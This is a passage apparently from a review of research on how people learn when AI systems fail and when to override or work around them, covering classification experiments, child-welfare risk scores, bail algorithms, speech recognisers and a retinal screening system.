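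The description helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer identified these birds less accurately than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes. Those who also saw the description did about as well as people without the AI, since they could tell the two woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look. With satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, and people could catch the AI's errors without a warning.

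On hotel reviews, the descriptions made no difference in the weak groups. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know what to do when they learned the AI was probably wrong. But a review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's answer on ordinary reviews and reversed it on flagged ones would have been right on 26 of 30, or 87%. People don't seem to switch answers just because they know the AI's is probably wrong when they can't see for themselves why the other would be right.

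The researchers also suggest that descriptions made people trust the AI more on ordinary cases, because its failures seemed confined to a few known groups. This would be the opposite of the general loss of trust that Dietvorst and colleagues saw, but the evidence for it is weak. People were more accurate on ordinary cases with the AI than without it, whether or not they saw descriptions, and the descriptions did not significantly change how much people said they trusted it.

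People who saw descriptions also became more accurate during the session, by about 0.6 percentage points per review and 0.3 per bird, so they may have needed practice to use the descriptions well. Developers could provide similar descriptions with each new version of a model if they knew which groups of inputs it handled poorly and could detect those groups automatically.

Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, extend the idea to tasks in which an operator manages a changing process instead of judging separate cases. As the title indicates, people performed better with the AI when its weaknesses were explained to them. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites the experiment in arguing that guidance should help most when people and the AI are good at different kinds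 of cases. That would fit both the woodpeckers, which people could identify and the AI couldn't, and the exam questions, on which people had little to add.

A developer who doesn't know where a system fails can still warn users that it sometimes does. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* tested such a warning with non-experts doing a simulated medical task. The warning helped, and the researchers found no evidence that its effect depended on whether the AI made false positives or false negatives. But a general warning gives people no reason to doubt one recommendation more than another, so to act on it they have to check more of the recommendations, including correct ones.

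### Knowing how a system works and knowing when it fails

These lessons and descriptions mostly told people where an AI was weak without explaining why. In the Wikipedia experiment there was nothing to explain, because the researchers had made the AI wrong about certain topics. *From Use to Oversight* instead tested an explanation of how a system works that didn't indicate where it makes errors.

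In this experiment, 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools wrote a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five ways to continue the text. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use it. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions, how the program filters them and how the user's text affects them. The researchers had the assistant add a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions.

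The group with the longer video understood the assistant better but handed in letters with more errors. Of the suggestions they accepted, 22.6% contained a planted mistake, compared with 14.6% in the other group. In a 300-word letter, that came to about 3.3 faulty suggestions instead of 1.8. If people had chosen suggestions at random, 40% would have contained a mistake, so both groups were avoiding mistakes. In interviews, most people said they had noticed them.

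The researchers suggest that the explanation made the assistant seem more competent, so people checked it less. Hearing that the program filters its suggestions might well give that impression. But the result is fragile. The comparison of accepted suggestions was exploratory, and only the difference in faulty suggestions per word was significant. The short-video group had 16 native English speakers and the other group had ten, and when the researchers adjusted for native language, that difference fell just short of significance. They didn't make the same adjustment for errors in the finished letters, where people had written more than half the text themselves and could have added their own mistakes. In an earlier pilot with eight people, the difference was reversed. Mistakes appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who had the fuller explanation, compared with 22% for the others.

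Even if the effect is real, the experiment doesn't show that understanding a system is useless for predicting its errors. The program chose at random which suggestions to spoil, so knowing how the assistant worked couldn't have helped people predict which ones were faulty, and they could find the mistakes only by reading.

When errors do follow from how a system works, people can sometimes predict them if they also know something about the task, as the doctor with the age-based classifier did. *From Use to Oversight* cites research on adaptive cruise control, in which drivers who understood the system's logic were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to operate it. Drivers can see the road and know what safe driving looks like, so they can compare what the system will do with what it should do. Knowing that a language model suggests likely continuations helps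 a writer much less, because both good and bad sentences can be likely.

Understanding how a system works may help people more with changing its input, as with Kulesza and colleagues' music recommender, than with deciding when to override it. The writing assistant had a box for instructions, and people who had seen the longer video tended to write fuller ones. One person, for example, asked it to bring out their work in universities, in mental health and in training clinicians, where others wrote "highlight digital skills". The difference rested on a handful of cases, and independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone showed no benefit.

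## Overriding risk scores at work: child-abuse call screeners and bail judges

Most of the experiments so far lasted a single session, and the researchers knew the right answers. People who use risk scores at work may see thousands of cases over several years, which gives them far more chance to notice where a score fails. But they often never find out whether a decision was right, and neither do the researchers who study them.

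### A fault in the Allegheny screening tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect. State law requires an investigation of some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. For the rest, call workers decide whether to send an investigator ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts from county records whether someone will report the child again and whether the child will go into foster care. Workers see a single score from 1 to 20, the highest for any child in the report. If any child's foster-care score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to screen it out.

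Some time after the launch, the county discovered that many scores were wrong. Database queries had been returning zeros for some facts about a family, so a long history could look like a short one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores less than right ones. They recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score the worker had seen. An experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant deliberately showing workers false scores in real child-abuse cases.

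The same researchers later revised their analysis in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), which examined 10,946 reports from the first 17 months. The displayed score was too low in 53% of them and too high in 24%, though usually by only a few points. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had a flag, 1,958 had none, while only 41 other reports had one by mistake.

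Workers did not simply follow the tool, and they treated reports with the same displayed score differently. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that when the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, workers screened in almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. When a flag was missing, they screened in the case about as often as when it was shown, even if the displayed foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

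These decisions also seem to have been good. Among the cases with scores of 11 to 15 that workers screened in, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

There is much less evidence about scores that were too high. Workers screened in 66% of all flagged cases and 57% of those with a mistaken flag. With only about 41 mistaken flags, the second figure has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. In the revised analysis, by contrast, workers seemed more likely to screen in a case if it had a mistaken flag, and investigators seemed less likely to find that the families in those cases needed services. Neither result was statistically significant, but both are consistent with workers accepting bad recommendations because rejecting one means asking a supervisor.

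### What the workers knew

A worker can reject a wrong score either because they have learned that the tool fails on a certain kind of family, or because they know something about this particular family that the score leaves out or gets wrong. The first is knowledge of the tool's error boundary.

The second explanation fits Allegheny better. Workers heard about the allegation and could look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had read them as zeros. Someone who saw several earlier reports in the file would take the case seriously without suspecting that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had shown the facts it was using instead of only a number.

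A worker who never looked at the score would produce much the same gap between 60% and 30%. The cases with scores that were too low were riskier than others with the same displayed score, and a worker would have seen this in the records.

Workers still took the tool into account. In the revised analysis, after the launch they screened in 77% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. This is odd, because most of the cases that deserved a flag never got one. Fogliato and colleagues point out that most of these cases still had fairly high displayed scores, and suggest that the tool may also have led workers to pay more attention to a family's history in general. If so, using it improved their judgement even of cases it scored wrongly.

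These results are harder to interpret because the fault was not random. Among cases with the same correct score, the odds that workers would screen in a case were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. A falsely low score should not make anyone more worried, so these families probably differed in other ways. The researchers could not reproduce the fault, so they could not find similar families from before the launch and check how workers had treated them.

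The recalculated scores may also include later information. For example, the person recorded as the perpetrator can change as a case develops. If an investigation added damaging facts to the record, a case could have a higher recalculated score partly because a worker had screened it in. The researchers expect such changes to have had less effect than the zeros.

Checking whether workers improved with practice can help distinguish the two explanations. Fogliato and colleagues got similar results when they limited the period after the launch to the three months from December 2016 to February 2017. Workers therefore don't seem to have needed the full 17 months to develop this ability, though they had already used the tool for four months before those three months began.

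During those first four months, the tool also displayed a score of 0 for newborns. This fault would have made a better test, because it was as simple and regular as any error boundary in the factory game, and workers could have learned it in a few calls. But the analysis includes only cases for which the tool had estimated a score, so it doesn't show how workers responded to the zeros.

Once the county repairs the fault, a worker who has learned to mentally raise certain scores has to unlearn that habit, as after any incompatible update, while a worker who judges from the file does not. But judging from the file takes time and skill. Many of the Allegheny workers had learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

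### Learning a tool without hearing what happened

The call workers also had little chance to learn where the risk score failed. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that they did not hear what happened to the families they screened in or out, except in rare cases when a child died or nearly died. Investigators worked in separate offices and seldom met the call workers.

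The screeners could still learn a good deal about how the tool behaved, because they saw both the family's records and the score on every call and could notice what tended to raise the score. But this is closer to learning a decision boundary, and without seeing outcomes they couldn't tell which scores were wrong.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed the workers. How much workers relied on the score depended partly on whether they had information about a family that the tool lacked, on pressure from the agency, and on their beliefs about the tool's strengths and weaknesses. These beliefs are mental models like those that players form in the laboratory, but the workers rarely had outcomes to check them against.

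Workers were also aware that the tool predicts events over the following months or years, while they had to decide whether a report justified an investigation now. An accurate forecast can therefore still be a poor reason to send someone to the house. The tool's error boundary depends on what counts as a right answer, and the workers and the tool's designers did not fully agree on that.

### Racial gaps with and without the workers

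Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had screened in every child with a high score. The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper, repeated the comparison:

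| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The tool alone would have screened in many more children of both groups, so Fogliato and colleagues evened the comparison by having it screen in the same share of reports as the workers did. The gap between reports involving Black children and other reports was then 15 points for the tool alone and 9 points for workers using it, the same as before the launch.

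So workers kept the tool from widening the gap, but they did not clearly narrow the gap in their own decisions. Rittenhouse and colleagues, using data from 2010 to 2019, did find that the gap narrowed, from 10.9 points to about 7.6. The change was largest among the highest-risk cases, where the default was to investigate. Two of the three researchers disclose that they had built the tool.

A smaller gap doesn't show that workers knew which scores were wrong. In a summary of the Cheng paper, the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse, and said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A worker who reasons this way will give old convictions less weight in every decision, whether or not they predict harm. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers overrode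 the score differently depending on the child's race. They attribute the smaller gap to the other facts workers considered.

It is also unclear whether workers made the decisions more accurate. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for workers using it. Stapleton and colleagues now draw no conclusion about which was more accurate.

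### When only some outcomes are visible

Accuracy is hard to measure here because the decision affects which outcomes anyone can observe. An investigator visits and records what they find if a worker screens in a report, but the agency may never learn what was happening in the home if the worker screens it out. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a screen-out as a mistake if the child enters foster care within six months. If nobody reports the child again, the screen-out will usually count as correct, even if the family is abusing the child.

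The same problem affects the evidence that Allegheny workers overrode the score wisely. Investigators could confirm that a family needed services only if a worker had screened it in, so they could not tell how many families with similar needs were screened out.

Bail judges face a clearer version of this problem. A judge may later learn that a released defendant missed a court date or was arrested again, but can't learn whether a detained defendant would have behaved well. Suppose a judge detains 100 people against advice to release them, and only 15 would have missed court or been arrested again. The judge never finds out that the other 85 detentions were mistakes. If the judge instead releases 100 people against advice to detain them, every failure is visible. Judges who learn from this lopsided evidence may become too cautious and have no way to notice.

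Researchers can get around this if they find an outcome that is recorded whatever the decision. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a field experiment with a child-protection agency in Colorado, used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated their families.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The agency's tool, similar to Allegheny's, scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of going into foster care within two years. Teams of about five people discussed each report and decided together. Over 17 months, a computer randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. The trial included 4,681 children.

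Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. On an index that combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, they scored 0.05 standard deviations lower. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and the researchers had specified the six measures in advance but not how to combine them.

Teams with the score investigated more of the children who turned out to be suffering harm and fewer of those in better health, though they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led teams to talk more about family structure and recent changes at home. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from searching through the family's history and let them concentrate on the new allegation.

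One possible reason the score helped these teams is that they knew the tool used a family's past records but not the current allegation. Before the trial, the agency trained them with examples of how this could affect scores. A child with no history could get a low score even if the caller described clear sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history could get a high score even if the new report did not describe abuse or neglect.

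This training, a form of onboarding, taught workers part of the tool's error boundary by telling them a fact about how the tool works. They could use that fact without learning how cases turned out, because someone had just read them the information the tool was missing.

The trial compared teams that could see the score with teams that could not, so it doesn't directly measure the value of overriding the score. The law didn't allow a third group in which the tool made the decisions. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how such a group would have done, and concluded that the teams probably did better than the tool would have alone.

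### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Overrides had much worse results among bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or committing a new offence, and recommended release or detention. Judges rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

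A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if the judge predicts it perfectly well. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

**Δ*M* = *M*(judge) − *M*(algorithm)**

*M*(judge) is the share of the judge's released defendants who later missed court or were arrested again. *M*(algorithm) is what this share would have been if the algorithm had released the same proportion of defendants, starting with those with the lowest risk scores. If *M*(judge) is higher than *M*(algorithm), the judge's overrides made the decisions less accurate.

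The second quantity can't be observed directly, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained. But the city assigned judges by a rota, so different judges saw similar defendants, and some released many more of them than others. Suppose that among defendants below a certain score, one judge releases 80% and sees misconduct in 14% of those released, a second releases 90% and sees 16%, and a third releases 95% and sees 17%. These points lie on a line that reaches 18% at a release rate of 100%, so 18% is the estimated misconduct rate if everyone below that score were released, as the algorithm would do. This works only if the line continues as expected, but several ways of drawing it gave similar results.

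Without the rota, the researchers could have said only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Those limits come from the most and least favourable assumptions about detained defendants.

They use it to estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had picked defendants to release at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 reports the same 90–10 split. These estimates are for the group as a whole, and the figures for individual judges are too imprecise to identify reliably which ones did better than the algorithm.

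The better judges' success, like that of the Allegheny workers, seems to come mainly from facts about the case. They don't seem to have learned where the algorithm does badly in any obvious way, since they overrode it about as often as the other judges did, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data it used. But they differed in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

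Experience alone doesn't explain the difference either, because the two groups had spent similar numbers of years on the job. Some judges may have learned the wrong lessons. After a case in which someone on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, and misconduct among those they released did not measurably fall.

These studies don't show that call workers are better than judges at overriding a score. The call workers could search a large set of records, while the judges usually decided from a short report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The law also gives judges a single goal that researchers can measure, but child-protection workers have several, so nobody has been able to grade them individually in the same way. The Allegheny averages could come from a few workers who corrected most of the wrong scores and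 many who corrected none.

Overrides also depend on how a decision might affect the person who makes it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. Advice to be lenient raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because judges expected less blame for decisions that followed it. Judges may therefore accept recommendations they believe are wrong, so a record of overrides alone can't show what they know about the algorithm's errors.

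## Changing the input: speech recognisers and medical photographs

Someone whose phone misrecognises a sentence can say it again differently, whereas a judge who distrusts a risk score can override it but can't change the record behind it. People can also reword a prompt, or shift their gaze when a device selects the wrong object. People who change the input in these ways find out at once whether the new attempt worked. But a single success is weak evidence about why it worked, so they can easily learn a remedy that has no effect.

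### How people speak after an error

People often respond to a misrecognition by hyperarticulating, which means speaking more slowly, pausing more between words and pronouncing sounds more fully. *Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998) measured this by having 20 people register for a conference and rent a car by speaking into the boxes of an on-screen form. They thought they were using a working recogniser, but a hidden assistant handled their requests and software inserted errors at random in about one box in five. For each error, the form showed either question marks or the wrong words, such as "Sport Coupe" for the name Nancy Green, and the person had to repeat the entry once or twice before the right text appeared.

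The researchers compared about 638 pairs of recordings in which someone said the same words just before and just after an error:

| Feature of speech | Average change after an error |
|---|---|
| Number of pauses | +44% |
| Total length of pauses | +40% |
| Time spent speaking, without pauses | +8.5% |
| Slips and hesitations | −38.5% |
| Loudness | less than +0.5% |

Loudness rose here by less than half a decibel, which few listeners would notice, whereas people often raise their voices for a listener who is hard of hearing.

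When only one word on the form was wrong, people adjusted their speech most around that word. They lengthened the word by 18% and the rest of the phrase by 9%, and they lengthened the pauses next to the word from 72 to 179 milliseconds.

Stent, Huffman and Brennan (2008) also staged errors by a simulated recogniser, in *Adapting speaking after evidence of misrecognition*. Their speakers, too, pronounced the misrecognised words more clearly than the surrounding words, and gradually returned to normal speech if no more errors followed. Burnham, Joeffry and Rice (2010), in *Computer- and Human-Directed Speech Before and After Correction*, cite a figure of four to seven utterances for this return. In their own experiment, 24 students answered questions from an animated talking head and from a person on a screen. The students made their vowels more distinct after either listener got something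 wrong. They also spoke with more distinct vowels to the animated head than to the person, as people do when they talk to foreigners.

After the session, 70% of the people in Oviatt and colleagues' experiment said that changing how they spoke had helped correct the errors. Most of them mentioned speaking more clearly or more slowly. Neither could have made a difference, because the software inserted the errors regardless of what the person said.

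People can learn the same false lesson from a real recogniser. Suppose it gets nine sentences in ten right, regardless of how carefully the person speaks. Someone who slows down after every error will find that the slow version works nine times out of ten. They would have to repeat some sentences in their normal voice to discover that slowing down doesn't help, and a person trying to rent a car has little reason to do that.

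### When careful speech went with more errors

Oviatt and colleagues worried that hyperarticulation would cause more recognition errors. Recognisers of the 1990s matched sounds to patterns learned from ordinary speech, and slow speech full of pauses fits those patterns less well. If the recogniser also gets the repetition wrong, the speaker may exaggerate even more, which can cause further errors.

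Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000), in *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, studied recordings of TOOT, a telephone service that gave train times. TOOT misrecognised people's corrections more often than the other things they said, whether or not the corrections were hyperarticulated. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts (2006) gave a fuller account in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, which analysed 2,328 turns by 39 students. Two of the researchers listened to each turn for hyperarticulation and heard it in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns. TOOT misrecognised 70% of the hyperarticulated corrections and 52% of the other corrections.

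Hyperarticulation could have caused only some of these failures. About 61% of all corrections failed, and 52% would still have failed if the hyperarticulated ones had failed only as often as the others. The gap of 18 percentage points between the two groups may also overstate the harm, because people probably speak most carefully when saying a name that the system has already failed to recognise.

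With other recognisers, Stent and colleagues found no sign that hyperarticulation made recognition worse. *Speech and Speech Recognition during Dictation Corrections* describes an experiment in which people thought they were correcting a dictated text by repeating parts of it. They hyperarticulated even before the first error. When two real recognisers processed the recordings, the commercial program Dragon NaturallySpeaking did slightly better on the hyperarticulated speech. A recogniser built with the research toolkit HTK had serious trouble, but mainly with words that people repeated in isolation. So a habit that helps human listeners could fail with a machine, depending on the recogniser.

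Repeated corrections did not help much with TOOT either. On average, TOOT got 43% of the travel details wrong in a first correction, 57% in a second and 63% in a third. Some of this rise is selection, since only people whose first correction failed made a second, and they may have had the hardest names or times. But users also spoke more slowly and at a higher pitch with each attempt. Litman and colleagues take this as a sign that users were not learning to change their speech in ways that helped the system.

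What people said also mattered. Exact repetitions had an error rate of 45%, compared with 72% for paraphrases and 90% for corrections that added new information. A paraphrase or an extra detail often helps a person who has misunderstood, but at many points in the conversation TOOT could recognise only a short list of expected answers, such as the names of cities. If someone answered a question about the destination and corrected the departure time in the same reply, that reply was not on the list, and pronouncing it more clearly would not have helped.

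### Slow, whispered and mixed speech in 2026

Recent recognisers learn from far more varied speech than TOOT's did, and there is some evidence that slowing down now helps. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), Tuttösí, Lim and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's widely used recogniser, on synthetic sentences containing easily confused words such as "pill" and "peel". Whisper got 21.4% of these words wrong at the original speed and 16.4% when the researchers stretched the whole sentence to 1.6 times its length. The improvement was statistically significant only for sentences with one such word.

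Slowing the sentences also changed which mistakes Whisper made. By the researchers' figures, it confused the two words of a pair about 15% of the time at the original speed and about 5% of the time at the slower speed. But other errors, such as "peak" for "peel", rose from about 6% to 11%.

French speakers who listened to similar English sentences had a different pattern of errors. Slowing all the speech helped them with words like "peel" but raised their errors on words like "pill" from 16.9% to 29.7%. The changes that make speech easier for people can therefore still differ from those that help machines, though no longer in the way Oviatt and colleagues feared.

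This is only a partial test of hyperarticulation. The original sentences were faster than the speech program's normal pace, so there was more to gain from slowing them. The stretching was also much greater than in Oviatt and colleagues' study, where participants lengthened their repeated phrases by about 11%. It did not add extra pauses, which were the largest change in human speech. Those pauses could matter in live dictation, where the software uses silence to detect when the speaker has finished.

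People also change how they speak for reasons unrelated to errors, such as whispering in an office. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven live dictation systems in October and November 2026. They measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct text. On messages that one speaker read aloud in a quiet room, Zoom Scribe and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate was 34.7% and GPT-Live's was 8.8%. Most of Zoom's extra errors were missing words.

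Other speakers showed the same pattern. In recordings of 107 people whispering, four systems lost between 7% and 31% of the words, while six others lost less than 2%. If someone learns that whispering works with one of the better systems and then switches to one of the others, the new system will look just as good until they whisper. They are in much the same position as the doctor whose readmission classifier began to fail on elderly patients.

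The fault may lie in a step before the recogniser. Many dictation apps use a program called a voice activity detector to decide which parts of the sound contain speech. When Mansoor and colleagues put one in front of Whisper and had it discard whatever it classed as silence, the error rate on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. Pronouncing each whispered word more carefully would address the wrong problem, because the sound was not reaching Whisper. Speaking up, or turning off the detector if the app allows it, would make more sense.

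Changing a setting can also reduce errors more than changing one's voice. The researchers tested recordings in which the speech switched from one language to another. With only English selected, Gemini, Deepgram and the researchers' own installation of Whisper lost the non-English part in 86% to 99% of recordings. With both languages selected, they lost it in 33% to 46%. Three other systems lost it in at most 20%.

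### Guessing at a remedy

With so many possible causes, people tend to try things until something works. Myers, Furqan and colleagues (2018), in *Patterns for How Users Overcome Obstacles in Voice User Interfaces*, watched 12 people use a voice-controlled calendar over three sessions. After a failure, participants sometimes spoke with exaggerated clarity, shortened the request, reworded it, added information or started again. Some gave up, and some settled for an entry they had not asked for. Settling means knowingly making a false accept, which can be reasonable if the mistake is small and another attempt would probably fail.

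Participants were more likely to guess new wording than to look at the on-screen help or recall what had worked before. Errors in recognising or interpreting speech were the most common obstacle, but other obstacles were more likely to confuse or frustrate people. For example, a request for something the calendar could not do would fail however the person said it. Someone who mistook this for a speech error could try every tactic on the list without learning anything.

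The study was small, and the researchers described what people did without testing which tactic worked best. None of these tactics was sure to work, unlike the compute button in the factory game, and the calendar's users had little idea what each was good for.

### Who has to adapt most

Speech recognisers make more errors for some speakers than for others. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems had a higher rate for Black speakers. The error rate was at least 50% for more than a fifth of the clips from Black speakers and for fewer than 2% of the clips from white speakers.

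The researchers also compared short phrases in which Black and white speakers had used exactly the same words, and the error rate for Black speakers was still nearly twice as high. The systems were therefore having trouble with pronunciation. To remove that difficulty, speakers would have had to change their accent rather than simplify or reword their requests.

In *"I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive"* (2021), Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues asked 30 African American users to keep a diary of voice technology errors. Participants described changing the way they spoke so that the devices would understand them. Some took the errors as a sign that the technology had not been made for people like them. Giving up one's own way of speaking to use a device is a greater burden than slowing down for a few seconds, and error rates don't measure it. The study relied on what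 people reported, so it doesn't show how much the changes improved recognition.

Koenecke and colleagues tested systems on sale in 2019, and speech recognition has improved since. In Mansoor and colleagues' tests, the word error rate for English speech in quiet conditions ranged from 3.9% to 13.6%, depending on the system and its settings. We can learn little from these results about whether the racial gap has closed, because the speech came from one member of the research team, who read prepared messages in a mixture of American, South Asian, British and Irish accents. Conversation is also harder to transcribe than reading, so we can't measure progress by comparing the two sets of figures.

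Advice to speak more clearly is useless to some people. When a person stutters on "become", a recogniser may turn the repeated first syllable into separate words, and the person can't just choose not to repeat it. *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement* (2023) reports on changes to the recogniser instead. Removing the traces of stuttering from its transcripts cut the average word error rate from 25.4% to 18.1%. The median after the change was 6.1%, far below the average, so at least half of the speakers had fairly accurate transcripts while others still had very poor ones.

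Frequent errors give a person more chances to learn what a recogniser gets wrong, so the people it fails most often may come to understand it best. But these users are working to reach the level of service that others get without trying, whereas a CAJA player with a good mental model can earn more money.

### Photographs that a screening system rejected

In the Thai clinics that Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied, nurses had to adapt. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System* describes how 11 clinics used a Google system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that can cause blindness. Nurses already photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The new system could give a result during the visit, but only if the photograph was good enough.

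In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%. Its developers had made it strict for safety, so it could reject an image for a little blur or a dark patch even when the model might have made a confident prediction. This frustrated nurses, who could sometimes read the rejected images themselves and saw no sign of disease.

Rejecting a bad photograph protects the patient from a result based on it, and a rejection is far easier to notice than a confident wrong diagnosis. But under the rules of the study, a patient whose image the system could not grade had to see a specialist at another site, which could mean a long journey and a day without pay. Some nurses had learned something about when the system failed, and to spare patients this burden they used the response open to them, which was to discourage patients from taking part.

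Nurses also tried to change the input by retaking photographs and sometimes editing them, which took time in clinics where many patients were waiting. Pupils widen in a dark room and let more light into the camera, but only two of the 11 clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses at the other clinics might know what was wrong with a photograph and still be unable to take a better one.

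The researchers eventually changed the procedure instead of asking more of the nurses. An eye specialist reviewed the rejected images along with the patient's records, and a rejection no longer automatically meant that the patient had to travel. This gave the clinics a way to override a rejection, which the original rules had not provided.

### What users of a bird app wanted to know

The Merlin app suggests which species of bird is in a photograph or sound recording. Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 of its users for *"Help Me Help the AI"*. The app did not explain its identifications, so the researchers showed participants mock-ups of four kinds of explanation. One was a heatmap of the parts of the photograph that had influenced the answer. The others compared the photograph with similar pictures, listed features such as wing colour, or matched parts of the bird to parts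 of typical examples.

Participants wanted explanations to help them decide when to trust the app and get better at recognising birds themselves. They also hoped to learn how to give the app better photographs and recordings. For example, if an explanation showed that the app had relied on the wing because a branch hid the beak, a user might wait for the bird to turn its head. Participants tended to prefer explanations that referred to parts of the bird, as a birdwatcher's would.

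The users commented on mock-ups and described what they intended to do, but none of them took a new photograph after seeing an explanation. The interviews therefore show that users wanted this kind of help, but not that it would have worked. Oviatt and colleagues' participants were also sure that they knew how to make a recogniser work better, and they were wrong. An explanation of the app's answer may also not tell users how to take a better photograph. A heatmap can show that the app relied on the wing without showing whether a view of the beak would have changed the result.

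### What a failure reveals about its cause

These systems gave their users very different amounts of information to work with:

| System | What users saw after a failure | What they could tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Oviatt's simulated form | Question marks or the wrong words | Which entry had failed, and sometimes which word |
| TOOT, after rejecting an answer | A request to repeat it | That the answer had not registered, but not why |
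| Dictation app that discards quiet speech | A text with words missing | Which words were gone, but not that the app had treated them as silence |
| Thai screening system | A rejected photograph | That the quality of the photograph was the problem |
| Merlin | A suggested species, without reasons | Nothing about the cause, or even that the answer was wrong, unless they knew the bird |

The nurses knew the most about the cause but often could not act on it, while speakers could change their speech in many ways but had to guess which change would help.

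TOOT's users corrected errors differently depending on what the system had said. After it asked them to repeat themselves, 59% of their corrections were exact repetitions, which TOOT recognised better than paraphrases. When it had accepted the wrong information, only 32% were exact repetitions, and users more often left something out. A designer can therefore influence how users try to correct an error, even with a single sentence.

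One version of TOOT asked one question at a time and confirmed each answer. Its users made an average of 1.3 corrections per task, of which TOOT misrecognised 0.3. Another version let users say what they liked and confirmed nothing, and its users made an average of 7.1 corrections, of which TOOT misrecognised 4.8. Litman and colleagues' users also preferred the version with confirmations. But that version also limited what people could say at each step, so the comparison doesn't show how much the confirmations contributed.

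*Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a more precise kind of feedback, in which the system asks the speaker to repeat only the part it missed. In one example, it asked what had come before the words "there anything", and the reply restored most of a lost sentence. In others, the system misrecognised the reply too. A short fragment gives a recogniser little context, and the HTK recogniser had the most trouble with isolated words. Asking for the whole sentence again would supply more context, but the system might then misrecognise words it had got right the first time.

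## What people infer about a language model from its successes and failures

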